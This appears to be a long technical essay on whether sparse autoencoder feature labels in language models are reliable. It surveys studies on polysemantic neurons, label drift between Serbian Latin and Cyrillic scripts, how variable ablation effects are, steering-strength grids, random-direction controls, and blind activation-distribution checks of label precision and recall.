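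IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. The definition matters because a neuron can have one main function in Cammarata's sense and still have a label that misses a good share of its firings. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalisation and counts its results as related. Each step makes sense given the one before, but the label "iy" would still be wrong for "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

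The share of neurons with a single job also depends on how weak an activation we count. Cammarata acknowledges that a neuron's weaker activations tend to include more related things. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. These weak responses are at least related to the neuron's main job, unlike the Russian surnames in the invented example.

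### What this means for dictionary features

If neurons are cleaner than researchers believed, there is less need for a dictionary. Arora and colleagues found that a circuit of about a hundred neurons is enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, and that neuron circuits can be as small and as faithful as circuits of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the output of each MLP layer rather than the activations of its neurons. Using the activations instead made the neuron circuits about a hundred times smaller.

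But even when each of a model's neurons represents a single concept, an SAE can learn features that mix concepts that are separate in the model. In the examples above, the concepts started out completely separate, and the SAE's training objective alone produced the mixed chess feature and the absorbed "dogs" feature.

Many SAEs also take the residual stream as input, not the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs much more compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, the findings about neurons are weak evidence about features from the residual stream, where mixed meanings still have to be separated and some are more likely to stay mixed. However, Linsefors argues for this view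 without measuring how many features are mixed.

When Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, excluding one always-on part of the network, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the same holds for dictionary features, a second meaning that appears only when a feature fires weakly may contribute little to what the model normally does. A label that omits that meaning could still be a good summary of the feature's main role.

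Tigges and colleagues kept only 7.8% of neurons, but researchers may not be able to discard as much of the weaker activity in all models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. Although the share fell with size, the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

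Weak firings matter when someone uses the feature as a detector, even if they contribute little to the output. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever the chess feature is above zero, 3 of every 25 alarms will be false. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would remove these false alarms and still detect all the chess. It would not help a developer who steers with the feature, because steering at 10 adds 6v regardless of how weakly the feature fires on Russian surnames in ordinary text.

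## Labels that hold in one context and fail in another

Label drift occurs when a label fits a feature on the text that people used to write and check it, but fails on text in another language or from another task. The feature may respond to the labelled concept in one context but not in another, or it may fire in both contexts but change the output in different ways. In both cases, the input changes while the model and the feature stay the same.

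When a feature's firing changes between contexts, its label can have lower recall in one of them, and an overall score can hide the drop. Suppose a label has a recall of 0.93 on English text and 0.65 on Serbian text, and a test sample contains 99 English cases for every Serbian one. The overall recall is 0.99 × 0.93 + 0.01 × 0.65, which still rounds to 0.93. Additive steering wouldn't reveal the gap either, because it bypasses the encoder, which determines when the feature fires.

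*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) described a similar problem before sparse dictionaries became common. The study collected the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, an earlier language model. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Across four collections of text, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. A label based on one collection would have looked convincing there but failed on the others. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that a direction has one meaning everywhere.

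Label drift requires only a different input, but retraining can also make a label fail by changing the model itself. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained the small model Gemma-3-1B further on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task and kept its SAE fixed. In layer 22, the activations before and after training had an average cosine similarity of 0.960, where 1 means the same direction, but the similarity of the feature values was only 0.557. Two activations of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 still differ by about 28% of that length, which may be enough to switch many features on or off. A label that was right for the original model may therefore need rechecking after further training.

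### The same sentences in English, Russian and Serbian

To test for drift in firing, a researcher has to change the form of a text without changing its meaning. Serbian makes this unusually easy because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other without loss. For example, "Beograd" and "Београд" are the same word for Belgrade. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used the two scripts to test feature labels in Gemma-3-27B.

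Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professionally translated news, educational texts and travel guides. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, and Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases into Russian and Serbian, and native speakers corrected the results. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length in the same language and script.

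Karne recorded which of the 16,384 features in each layer's SAE were active, meaning above zero, at the final token of every text. An average of about 22 were active in layer 31. The overlap between two texts is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. For example, two sets of 20 features with 11 in common have an overlap of 11/29, or about 0.38.

Averaged over all layers, the overlap was 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian in Cyrillic. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, which differ in script, language and wording, had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many features therefore respond to something that stays the same in translation, as a label such as "Olympic athletes" would suggest.

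Karne then tested individual labels. A feature qualified for a sentence if it fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the labels using Neuronpedia's labelling system. A second Claude model sorted the labels, and Karne kept those that described content and discarded those about spelling, formatting or a particular language. This left 1,392 feature–sentence pairs in layer 53.

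If a label describes the content that makes a feature fire, the feature should also fire on the other versions of the sentence. A miss is a case where it doesn't. The table gives the percentage of misses in the four layers for which Neuronpedia had labels.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 1.02 |
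| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 1.35 |

In layer 53, the features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases but an average of 30.1% of Serbian sentences, about four times as many. Part of this gap arises because every feature was selected for having fired on the English original, which gives the English paraphrase an advantage. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The features also missed 96.3% of unrelated sentences in Serbian Cyrillic, so a miss rate of 34.6% means that they still responded to much of the content, though less reliably than in English.

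### Why the script gap isn't a gap in meaning

The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is cleaner because Karne used neither script to select features. Each pair of sentences has the same words in the same order, so both versions mean the same thing, and a feature that responded only to meaning would fire on both or on neither. But in layer 53, the features missed 25.6% of the Latin versions and 34.6% of the Cyrillic ones. The 95% interval for the ratio of Cyrillic to Latin miss rates is 1.23 to 1.48, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

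A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. Another feature, labelled "diseases and conditions", showed the opposite failure, firing on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about infectious diseases but not on the Latin one. A user could not predict either failure from the label.

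The model splits the same Serbian sentences into about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin letters. Karne found that this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts, so token count is unlikely to be the main cause. But the check covered all active features, averaged over all layers, so token count could still have a larger influence on the labelled features in layer 53, where the gap between the scripts was widest.

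Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text the model saw most often in training. English is the main language of roughly 40% to 45% of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian and under 0.3% for Serbian. By one estimate, about 70% of Serbian web use is in Latin script and 30% in Cyrillic. The miss rates are lower for the more common forms. However, this is a correlation across four forms of text, and the figures are for the web in general rather than Gemma's training data.

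Other research suggests that script matters even more for features tied to a particular language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for features that fire mainly on one language, then converted texts written in other scripts into Latin letters and repeated the search. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the two sets of features was typically below 0.3. A feature labelled "Hindi" might therefore respond only to Hindi in its usual script, so a label that named the script would be more accurate.

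The 0.73 overlap Karne found between the Serbian scripts doesn't contradict this. Karne counted every active feature, while Verma and colleagues counted only those associated with a language. Serbian speakers also use both scripts routinely, whereas a model probably sees much less Hindi in Latin letters, especially in the form that conversion software produces.

### When a miss isn't drift

In some of Karne's misses, the label had never fitted the feature. Karne read 60 of the missed sentences and judged that only 58% contained the labelled concept at least partly, even though 92% of the labels at least partly described their feature's top-activating examples. In the rest, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that didn't contain the concept.

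A feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners whose demands were unclear, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. If we judge the sentence unrelated to emergency preparedness, the English and Russian activations count against the label's precision, and the missing activation in Serbian Cyrillic doesn't count against its recall.

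Karne was the only judge and could see which script each feature had missed. Nobody did a matching check of the sentences on which the features did fire, so we can't convert the miss rates into recall for the labelled concepts alone. This problem affects the comparison between scripts less, because a concept that is absent from the Latin version is also absent from the Cyrillic version. Whatever the features respond to, their firing depends partly on the script.

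The model may still recognise the concept when the feature fails to fire. Karne points out that a related, more general feature may fire instead. For example, the model might represent the Polish skier through a feature for sport when the text is in Cyrillic. Absorption, which *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) also names as a cause of silent failures, could have the same result if a more specific feature fired instead on Cyrillic text. This matters for how we interpret the model, but the label is still unreliable, because someone who used the "Olympic athletes" feature as a detector would miss the sentence.

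Karne recorded only the final token, so a feature that fired on the Serbian word for "skier" but had returned to zero by the end of the sentence would count as a miss. The results might differ if any firing in the sentence counted.

The pattern holds beyond one labeller and one size of model. With labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the Cyrillic miss rate in layer 53 was 1.36 times the Latin rate. In the much smaller Gemma-3-1B, the features in the deepest layer tested missed 53.8% of Serbian sentences and 5.9% of English paraphrases. But Karne tested only Neuronpedia labels for Gemma models, and all three languages are European.

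Drift can occur within a single language too. Ronge and colleagues found a feature in Llama 3.1 labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It fired on words that followed "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not on "coffee" by itself. The label holds in some phrases about coffee and fails in others. The label "words that follow 'cup of' or 'drank'" would fit better and remove most of the apparent drift, because it includes the context.

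A feature can be sensitive to context and still match its label. Another of their features, labelled as covering coffee and its origins, fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa", which is consistent with its label. Drift is a mismatch between a feature and a particular label, so a better label can sometimes fix it. The label for the "Olympic athletes" feature is harder to fix. We could add "less reliable in Serbian Cyrillic", but that wouldn't tell us which Cyrillic sentences the feature will miss.

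### How one feature's effects vary across prompts

A feature can fire exactly where its label predicts and still affect the output differently from one prompt to the next. Hoang and colleagues measured this variation in ablation experiments on Gemma-2-2B. They took prompts on which a feature was active, rebuilt the layer 12 activation with and without the feature, and ran the remaining layers from each version. Both versions left out the SAE's error term, so they differed only in the feature being tested.

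Subtracting the model's original logits from its logits with the feature removed gives a list Δ with one number for every token in the vocabulary. A negative number means that removing the feature lowered that token's logit. Repeating this on up to 64 prompts shows how the feature's effect varies between them.

Ablation changes the layer 12 activation only along the decoder direction. But later layers combine this change with everything else in the prompt, so the resulting logit changes can point in quite different directions from one prompt to another.

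To test whether they point the same way, Hoang and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts:

C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ) over all i ≠ k

They required C to be at least 0.80 before they described a feature as having a single direction of effect. To see how strict this is, suppose that each effect consists of a shared part of length s and another part of length p that is perpendicular to the shared part and to the other prompts' varying parts. The similarity between any two effects is then

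cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ) = s² / (s² + p²)

This reaches 0.80 only if s is at least twice p. A feature with equal shared and varying parts would score 0.50 and fail.

Hoang and colleagues applied the test to features tied to fixed information, which they call value-like, and to features that support an operation, which they call pointer-like. In programming, a pointer holds the location of a value rather than the value itself.

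They found the value-like candidates through an editing task. An algorithm looked for features that could be copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris to make the model name Japan as the country, without changing other facts about Paris. The pointer-like candidates came from four tasks:

- copying a word that had followed an earlier sequence of random words
- giving the answer that the prompt had assigned to certain trigger words
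- completing rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin"
- translating words, which also draws on fixed knowledge

A candidate pointer-like feature had to be active just before the answer in at least 90% of a task's examples and across nearly all of the task's prompt designs.

The researchers used three types of SAE, which enforce sparsity differently. The table combines the researchers' more detailed categories. "Other pattern" mostly means that the effects stayed within a few directions.

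| Features | Number analysed | Single direction | Other pattern | Scattered | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three SAE types | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,090 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 435 | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 533 | 452 | 759 |

Single directions were rare in both groups, at no more than about 1.3% in any row. The groups differed in how often the effects followed some other pattern, which was 1.3% of pointer-like features and between 14% and 37% of value-like ones. This fits the idea that a feature about a country affects a limited range of answers, while a feature for copying can affect almost any word. (The 239 pointer-like cases include some features more than once, because the same feature could qualify for several tasks.)

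The method left two-thirds of the pointer-like cases and between 38% and 62% of the value-like ones unclassified. These features failed the test for a single direction, but we don't know what shape their effects take. Hoang and colleagues had also set aside thousands of value-like candidates that had too few usable effects to analyse, and they caution against extending their conclusions to the unclassified cases. All the results come from one layer of one small model.

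A feature can fail the test even if its label hasn't drifted, because C is computed over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a feature is labelled "promotes 'France'", and ablating it always lowers the logit of "France" by 1. If ablation also changes the other logits by a total length of 1, in a different way on each prompt, C is 0.50. The feature fails even though its label is right about "France" every time. The counts in the table therefore measure how rarely a feature has one fixed overall effect, not how many labels make wrong predictions.

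Twelve of the value-like features had effects that fell into distinct clusters, as we might expect from a feature that mixes two concepts. But Hoang and colleagues note that clusters can also reflect different prompt templates or token positions, so they don't prove that a feature has several meanings.

Answers to multiple-choice questions can also shift in different directions. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) reports that interventions on single SAE features had measurable effects but changed answers only occasionally, and not always for the better. Because this result pools many features, it doesn't show how often the same feature helps on one question and hurts on another. Effects can also change with steering strength, which Hoang and colleagues did not vary.

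### What to call a feature that copies

Hoang and colleagues tested whether the pointer-like features do anything important, since their scattered effects might suggest they don't. Using only examples the model had answered correctly before, they ablated all the candidates for a task together and measured how many answers it still got right. For comparison, they ablated equally large sets of other features that fired about as often and as strongly.

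| Task and SAE type | Features removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after removing comparison features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Trigger words, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Invented rules, Matryoshka Batch TopK | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |
| Copying, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |

The selected features mattered more than the comparison features in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, although the difference was small for copying with the ReLU SAE. Some features also recurred across tasks with different vocabularies and formats, which supports the idea that they help with a general operation. But removing a whole set doesn't show that each feature in it matters.

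A copying feature promotes whichever word the prompt supplies, so the direction of its effect on the logits depends on the prompt. If ablating it lowers only the logit of "apple" on one prompt and only the logit of "car" on another, the two effects have a cosine similarity of zero, even though the feature was copying a word from the prompt both times.

Someone who tested the feature only on the first prompt might label it "apple", and a successful ablation would seem to confirm this. After more prompts, they might find no common topic and label it "miscellaneous nouns". An accurate label would describe the rule instead: "when a sequence of words repeats, promotes the word that came next the first time". This rule would go in the output half of a label that separates input from output.

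Such a label predicts a different effect for each prompt, and each prediction is easy to check. If the sequence was first followed by "enlarged", ablating the feature when the sequence appears again should lower the logit of "enlarged". If we replace "enlarged" with "window" earlier in the prompt, the ablation should lower the logit of "window" instead. We should therefore measure consistency by how often the feature promotes the word that the rule picks out, rather than by whether its effect is the same in every prompt.

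The evidence from Hoang and colleagues doesn't establish that any particular feature detects repetition. A feature that marks the point where an answer is due could also be active on more than 90% of copying prompts, and removing it might also lower accuracy. To tell the two apart, we would need prompts with the same layout but no repeated sequence. Only the feature that marks the answer position should still be active on those prompts.

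## Steering strength, joint steering and random controls

Most of the steering tests described so far changed one feature by one amount. Such a test shows little even about the feature's output role, because steering at a different strength might have a different effect, and a change of the same size in a random direction might have affected the output just as much.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen arrange steering tests in a grid. The columns are positive and negative steering strengths, and the rows are what a researcher can steer with: a single feature, a set of features added together, or a random direction of matching size. Researchers usually check a label with only one combination of row and column. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested many more on three small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

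The experiments used additive steering at every token. For a single direction, the strength is the length of the added vector, which should be judged relative to the length of the activation h. That length averaged about 1,577 over the prompt in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama, so strengths of 500, 200 and 10 in these models are each between a quarter and a third of the activation's length. Layers of the same model can differ too. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the same set of coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force in layer 24 of a small model as in layer 22, and attributes a collapse in coherence to this difference.

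### One feature at many strengths

One of the Qwen features was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because the answers that activated it most strongly tended to open with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts". The researchers asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 answers to each at five steering strengths.

| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged as broken by a standard detector | Word variety (unsteered = 1) | Answers without heavy repetition |
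|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Turning the feature down to −1000 removed nearly all the disclaimers, but turning it up removed them as well. A test at −1000 alone would have missed this and seemed to confirm the label. At +500, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, and in one answer called itself "deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of this voice rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100. However, only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength avoided heavy repetition, so the new voice appeared mostly in damaged text.

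The label may also have been poor from the start. When the researchers showed the feature's top answers to two independent runs of Claude Opus 4.7, neither run mentioned disclaimers. Both described introspective reflection, which would make a contemplative voice at +500 unsurprising.

Gemma feature 3997, labelled "AI self-disclaimer" with an added comparison to humans, gives cleaner evidence. At a steering strength of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. Word variety was 0.98 of normal, and 88.9% of the answers were free of heavy repetition. From the label, a reader would expect fewer disclaimers but not the "we" voice. That voice did not simply replace the disclaimers, since 61.1% of the answers contained both. The figures come from only 36 answers per strength, to three prompts.

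Two more Qwen features show why the shape of the response isn't enough. The researchers measured the share of answers that used any of eight nouns, such as "consciousness" and "reality". With a feature labelled as humans creating art, the share rose from 0% at −1000 to 50.0% unsteered and 98.6% at +500, then fell to 91.7% at +1000. With a feature labelled "metaphysical questions", it rose slightly from 48.6% to 51.4%, then dropped to 1.4% at +1000. This pattern resembles the disclaimer feature's rise and fall, but the nouns disappeared at +1000 because 88.9% of the answers were word loops or nonsense.

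Steering that damages performance at one strength doesn't always do more damage at a higher one. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a direction for eagerness to use tools that hurt performance at middle strengths but produced a stable new behaviour at higher ones. Yet people mostly choose the strength by trial and error, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026).

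Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened 50 Qwen features, using 12,000 generated answers and a rule they had fixed in advance. The rule flagged one feature, but that feature produced broken text, so the screen found no further clean switch from one voice to another. This doesn't show that such switches are rare, because Qwen's text is usually already repetitive at the strengths that change its style, and the rule would have missed the disclaimer feature. The researchers give no estimate of how common the problem is.

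### Broken text that passes the usual checks

The standard detector in the table flags an answer that is under 20 characters long, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or contains a run of at least 21 identical characters. Steered models often fail by repeating whole phrases, which this detector can miss. For example, it passes a sentence of ten different words repeated five times, because no word directly follows itself.

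Measuring word variety reveals this failure. Word variety is the number of different words divided by the total number, compared with the same ratio for unsteered answers to the same prompts. The repeated sentence would score 10/50, or 0.2, before the comparison. But this measure misses other failures. In one experiment, word variety was 1.17 times the unsteered level while the standard detector flagged 54.2% of the answers.

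Another common check measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model, and rejects text more than twice as surprising as normal text. The broken text from the 50-feature screen passed at 1.3 times, because repetition is easy to predict, while the contemplative voice failed at 6.8 times. Anyone who relied on this check would tend to keep repetitive text and discard real changes of style. The researchers haven't calibrated their own thresholds against human ratings, so someone still has to read a sample of the answers.

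### Three features together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered three Qwen features, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer, and wonder or the cosmos, both separately and together. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left practical answers, such as a recipe for tomato soup, intact. When all three were suppressed at −500, the answers still had the layout of a recipe or a set of instructions, but were filled with invented codes such as "Vc. 100+" and "(CCL)".

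Three directions added together make a bigger push than one. The length of the sum depends on the cosines between the directions, which were −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110:

√(3 + 2(−0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)) ≈ 1.91

Joint steering at −500 therefore moves the activation by about 956, so it should be compared with steering along a single direction at about −1000. The researchers made that comparison using one of the features and 50 random directions, and measured how much steering along each one lengthened and rotated the activation.

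| Condition | Length after steering (before = 1) | Cosine with original | Answers with placeholder codes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, −500 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 4.8% to 18.7% |
| Philosophy feature alone, −1000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 0.2% to 6.0% |
| Random directions, −1000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 0.1% to 0.5% |

The size of a push and the angle through which it turns h are closely linked. If a push is at right angles to h and r times as long as h, the new vector is √(1 + r²) times as long as h, and the cosine of the angle between them is 1/√(1 + r²). With r = 1.2, these are 1.56 and 0.64. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every random direction is close to perpendicular to h, so a random push of the intended size will also turn h by roughly the intended angle.

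With both matched, the size of the disturbance alone can't explain the placeholder codes. The random directions still cut word variety to 0.65 of normal, about the same as the single feature did, while the three features cut it to 0.56. The three features differed from the random directions in the kind of damage they did. The six hits under random directions overstate the similarity, because three were ordinary text with brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)".

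The researchers also tried five other sets of three features, chosen for being active on practical answers and matched in size. None of the 360 answers produced with these sets contained the placeholder codes, though many were damaged in other ways. So the effect is specific to the original three features.

There is less evidence that the features have to act together. In the table, the intervals for three features and for one overlap. On Llama, suppression at matched size broke 20.8% of practical answers with three features, 12.5% with one, and none with random directions. This supports the claim that direction matters, but much of the difference between one feature and three may come from the size of the intervention.

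Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the model needs at least some of these features to write meaningful content. Their experiment doesn't quite test this, because subtracting a direction is different from switching a feature off. The philosophy feature averaged only about 12 higher on introspective answers than on practical ones, so subtracting 500 probably pushes the activation far beyond anything that occurs in ordinary text. Ablating all three features on the recipe prompt would test more directly whether recipes depend on them.

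### How strong a random control needs to be

In those experiments the features did more damage than random directions, but the reverse can happen. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, trained three models further on invented medical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. For each kind of detail, in three layers of each model, they picked the SAE feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the correct detail, which gave 36 cases.

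Seventeen of the 36 interventions met the usual standard, a large enough fall in log-probability on new examples. Only one passed a stricter test that also required the correct tokens to drop in the model's ranking and both effects to be at least five times as large as those of random directions. For names in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, random directions of the same size had a larger effect than the chosen feature in all 50 test pairs.

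Random directions can also be too weak a control, because most of them point away from the patterns along which a model's activations normally vary, whereas the decoder directions of other features follow those patterns. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated some tests with 20 other features from the same SAE. In layer 8 of Llama, the chosen feature had lowered the log-probability of names by 4.57, compared with 1.97 for random directions, but 14 of the 20 other features lowered it by more. This control takes little extra work for anyone who already has the SAE, and it better addresses why a label should apply to this feature rather than its neighbours.

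Researchers can write labels even for random directions. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B with 50 random directions in each of three layers. A judge model found a repeatable effect for 72%, 60% and 40% of them, respectively, and the researchers could describe some as "melancholic" or "grounded". Most of these effects varied from one type of prompt to another, though. Several real features had an effect more specific than a gloomy tone, which was to make a role-playing model return to its identity as an AI assistant, and none of the random directions did this.

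A steering experiment needs more than one random direction as a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. A feature no different from 20 random directions would still have a 1 in 21 chance of showing the largest effect, so 20 is about the fewest that can meet the usual 5% standard. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also matches random directions to its steering vectors by how much they disrupt answers to unrelated prompts. The steering vectors, which come from contrasting examples rather than an SAE, still had a clear advantage.

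### Dictionaries with random parts

Random controls can test a single feature or a whole dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while holding parts of each SAE at or near random values. They tested each SAE by copying feature values between prompts to edit facts, as Hoang and colleagues did with Tokyo and Paris. The score averaged two results: whether the intended fact changed and whether the others stayed the same.

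A normally trained SAE scored 0.72, and an SAE whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points scored 0.73. However, those constrained directions were only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Freezing the decoder completely, which kept its directions fully random, lowered the score to 0.56. This is not much better than an edit that changed nothing, which would score 0.5 because it would fail on the intended fact and succeed on the others.

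The result still matters for labels because the editing method learns which of many features to copy, so it can succeed even if no single feature represents a recognisable concept. Automatic labels also barely distinguished the two SAEs, predicting firings with 88% accuracy for the partly random one and 90% for the trained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found similar label scores even when the language model had random weights, although features from those models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

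### A model whose true features are known

We don't know the true features of a real language model, so we can't check SAE features against them. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a toy network that compresses 32 known features into eight numbers. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal trained SAEs on it, matched each of the 22 to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, and then ablated and steered the matched SAE features.

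In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matches never fired when the true feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. Most of those 17 were weak matches, but one had a cosine of 0.92, which would normally count as a success. In a good SAE, the same thing happened with 2 of the 22 matches, and both had cosines above 0.999.

The two near-perfect failures occurred because the toy network had stored some pairs of true features along the same line in opposite directions. The SAE learned one direction for each pair, and since its encoder passes only positive values, it fired for one member and never for the other. Steering the SAE feature with a negative sign still produced the undetected member. In one case, the target output moved 310 times as much as the other outputs did on average. A successful steering test would not have revealed that the SAE feature never detects the true feature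 that negative steering produces.

Bal's first steering code also had the opposite problem, showing no effect where there was one. It matched directions ignoring sign, then always pushed in the positive direction. In a test case where the true connection had a weight of −0.82, a push of +1 gave max(0, −0.82) = 0, because the network's output can't go below zero. The correct push of −1 gives max(0, 0.82) = 0.82. A researcher who saw only the zero might have rejected a correct label for the output role.

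These results come from one tiny network, and Bal warns against applying the rates to real models. In a first check on GPT-2, one of seven matched features never fired on its concept, but seven features are too few to conclude much from.

### The minimum controls, and what gets past them

Taken together, the failures above suggest a short list of controls for any steering result that someone wants to use as evidence.

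| Control | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|
| Several strengths of both signs, scaled to the activation's length | An effect that exists at one setting only, or a push in the wrong direction |
| At least 20 random directions of matching size, and as many other features from the same SAE | An effect that any large disturbance would have |
| Prompts that have nothing to do with the label | General damage, or an effect the label leaves out |
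| A loop detector, word variety and a person reading samples | Broken text counted as success |
| A second outcome measure, not used to choose the feature | A feature that looks good only because of how someone selected it |

Four strengths, 41 directions, six prompts and eight answers to each prompt make 7,872 short texts for one feature. That is manageable for a feature that an important claim depends on, but not for every feature in a dictionary of millions.

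A wrong label can still pass every control in the table, because none of them tests when the feature fires. The label "lemons" could pass for a feature that fires on all citrus fruit, "chess" for one that fires only on chess openings, and "Olympic athletes" for one that does not fire on some sentences about them in Cyrillic.

The one clean case that Lee and colleagues found has the same limit. Suppressing that feature made patients' names less likely in all nine prompt formats, including a Korean one. None of 20 other features had a comparable effect, and the model's scores on two medical tests and one general test changed by at most one point. This is good evidence that the feature helps the model produce those names. But we would expect the same result whether the correct label was "patients' names", "people's names" or "the first personal detail after a medical note".

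## Testing a label against everything the feature fires on

To find out whether a label describes what a feature responds to, researchers have to read text on which the feature fires weakly as well as strongly, and text on which it doesn't fire at all. An activation-distribution check does this systematically:

1. Run the model on a large and varied body of text, and record the feature's value at every token.
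2. Sort the firings by strength, divide them into bands and draw a random sample from each band. Draw another sample from the tokens where the feature is at zero.
3. Shuffle the samples and give them to judges who don't know which band a passage came from or whether the feature fired on it. The judges decide whether the label applies to a marked token.
4. Weight each band's result by the band's share of all firings to estimate label precision.
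5. Use the non-firing sample to estimate how many cases the feature missed, and from that the label's recall.
6. Report both estimates with intervals.

The judges need to be blind because people find patterns easily. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated anything. At least one annotator reported a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, although the two agreed on only four.

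### A worked example

Suppose judges check a feature's label and get the invented results below.

| Band of firings | Label fits | Mean activation | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 98% | 10 | 7% |
| Next 9% | 80% | 5 | 31% |
| Remaining 90% | 35% | 1 | 62% |

The label's precision over all firings is

0.01 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.35 ≈ 0.40

Someone who read only the top-activating examples would estimate that about 98% of the feature's firings fit the label. If the top 20 snippets were typical of the top 1%, there would be about a two-in-three chance that all 20 fit the label. A plain average of the three bands gives 71%, which is also wrong because it gives the top 1% of firings the same weight as the bottom 90%.

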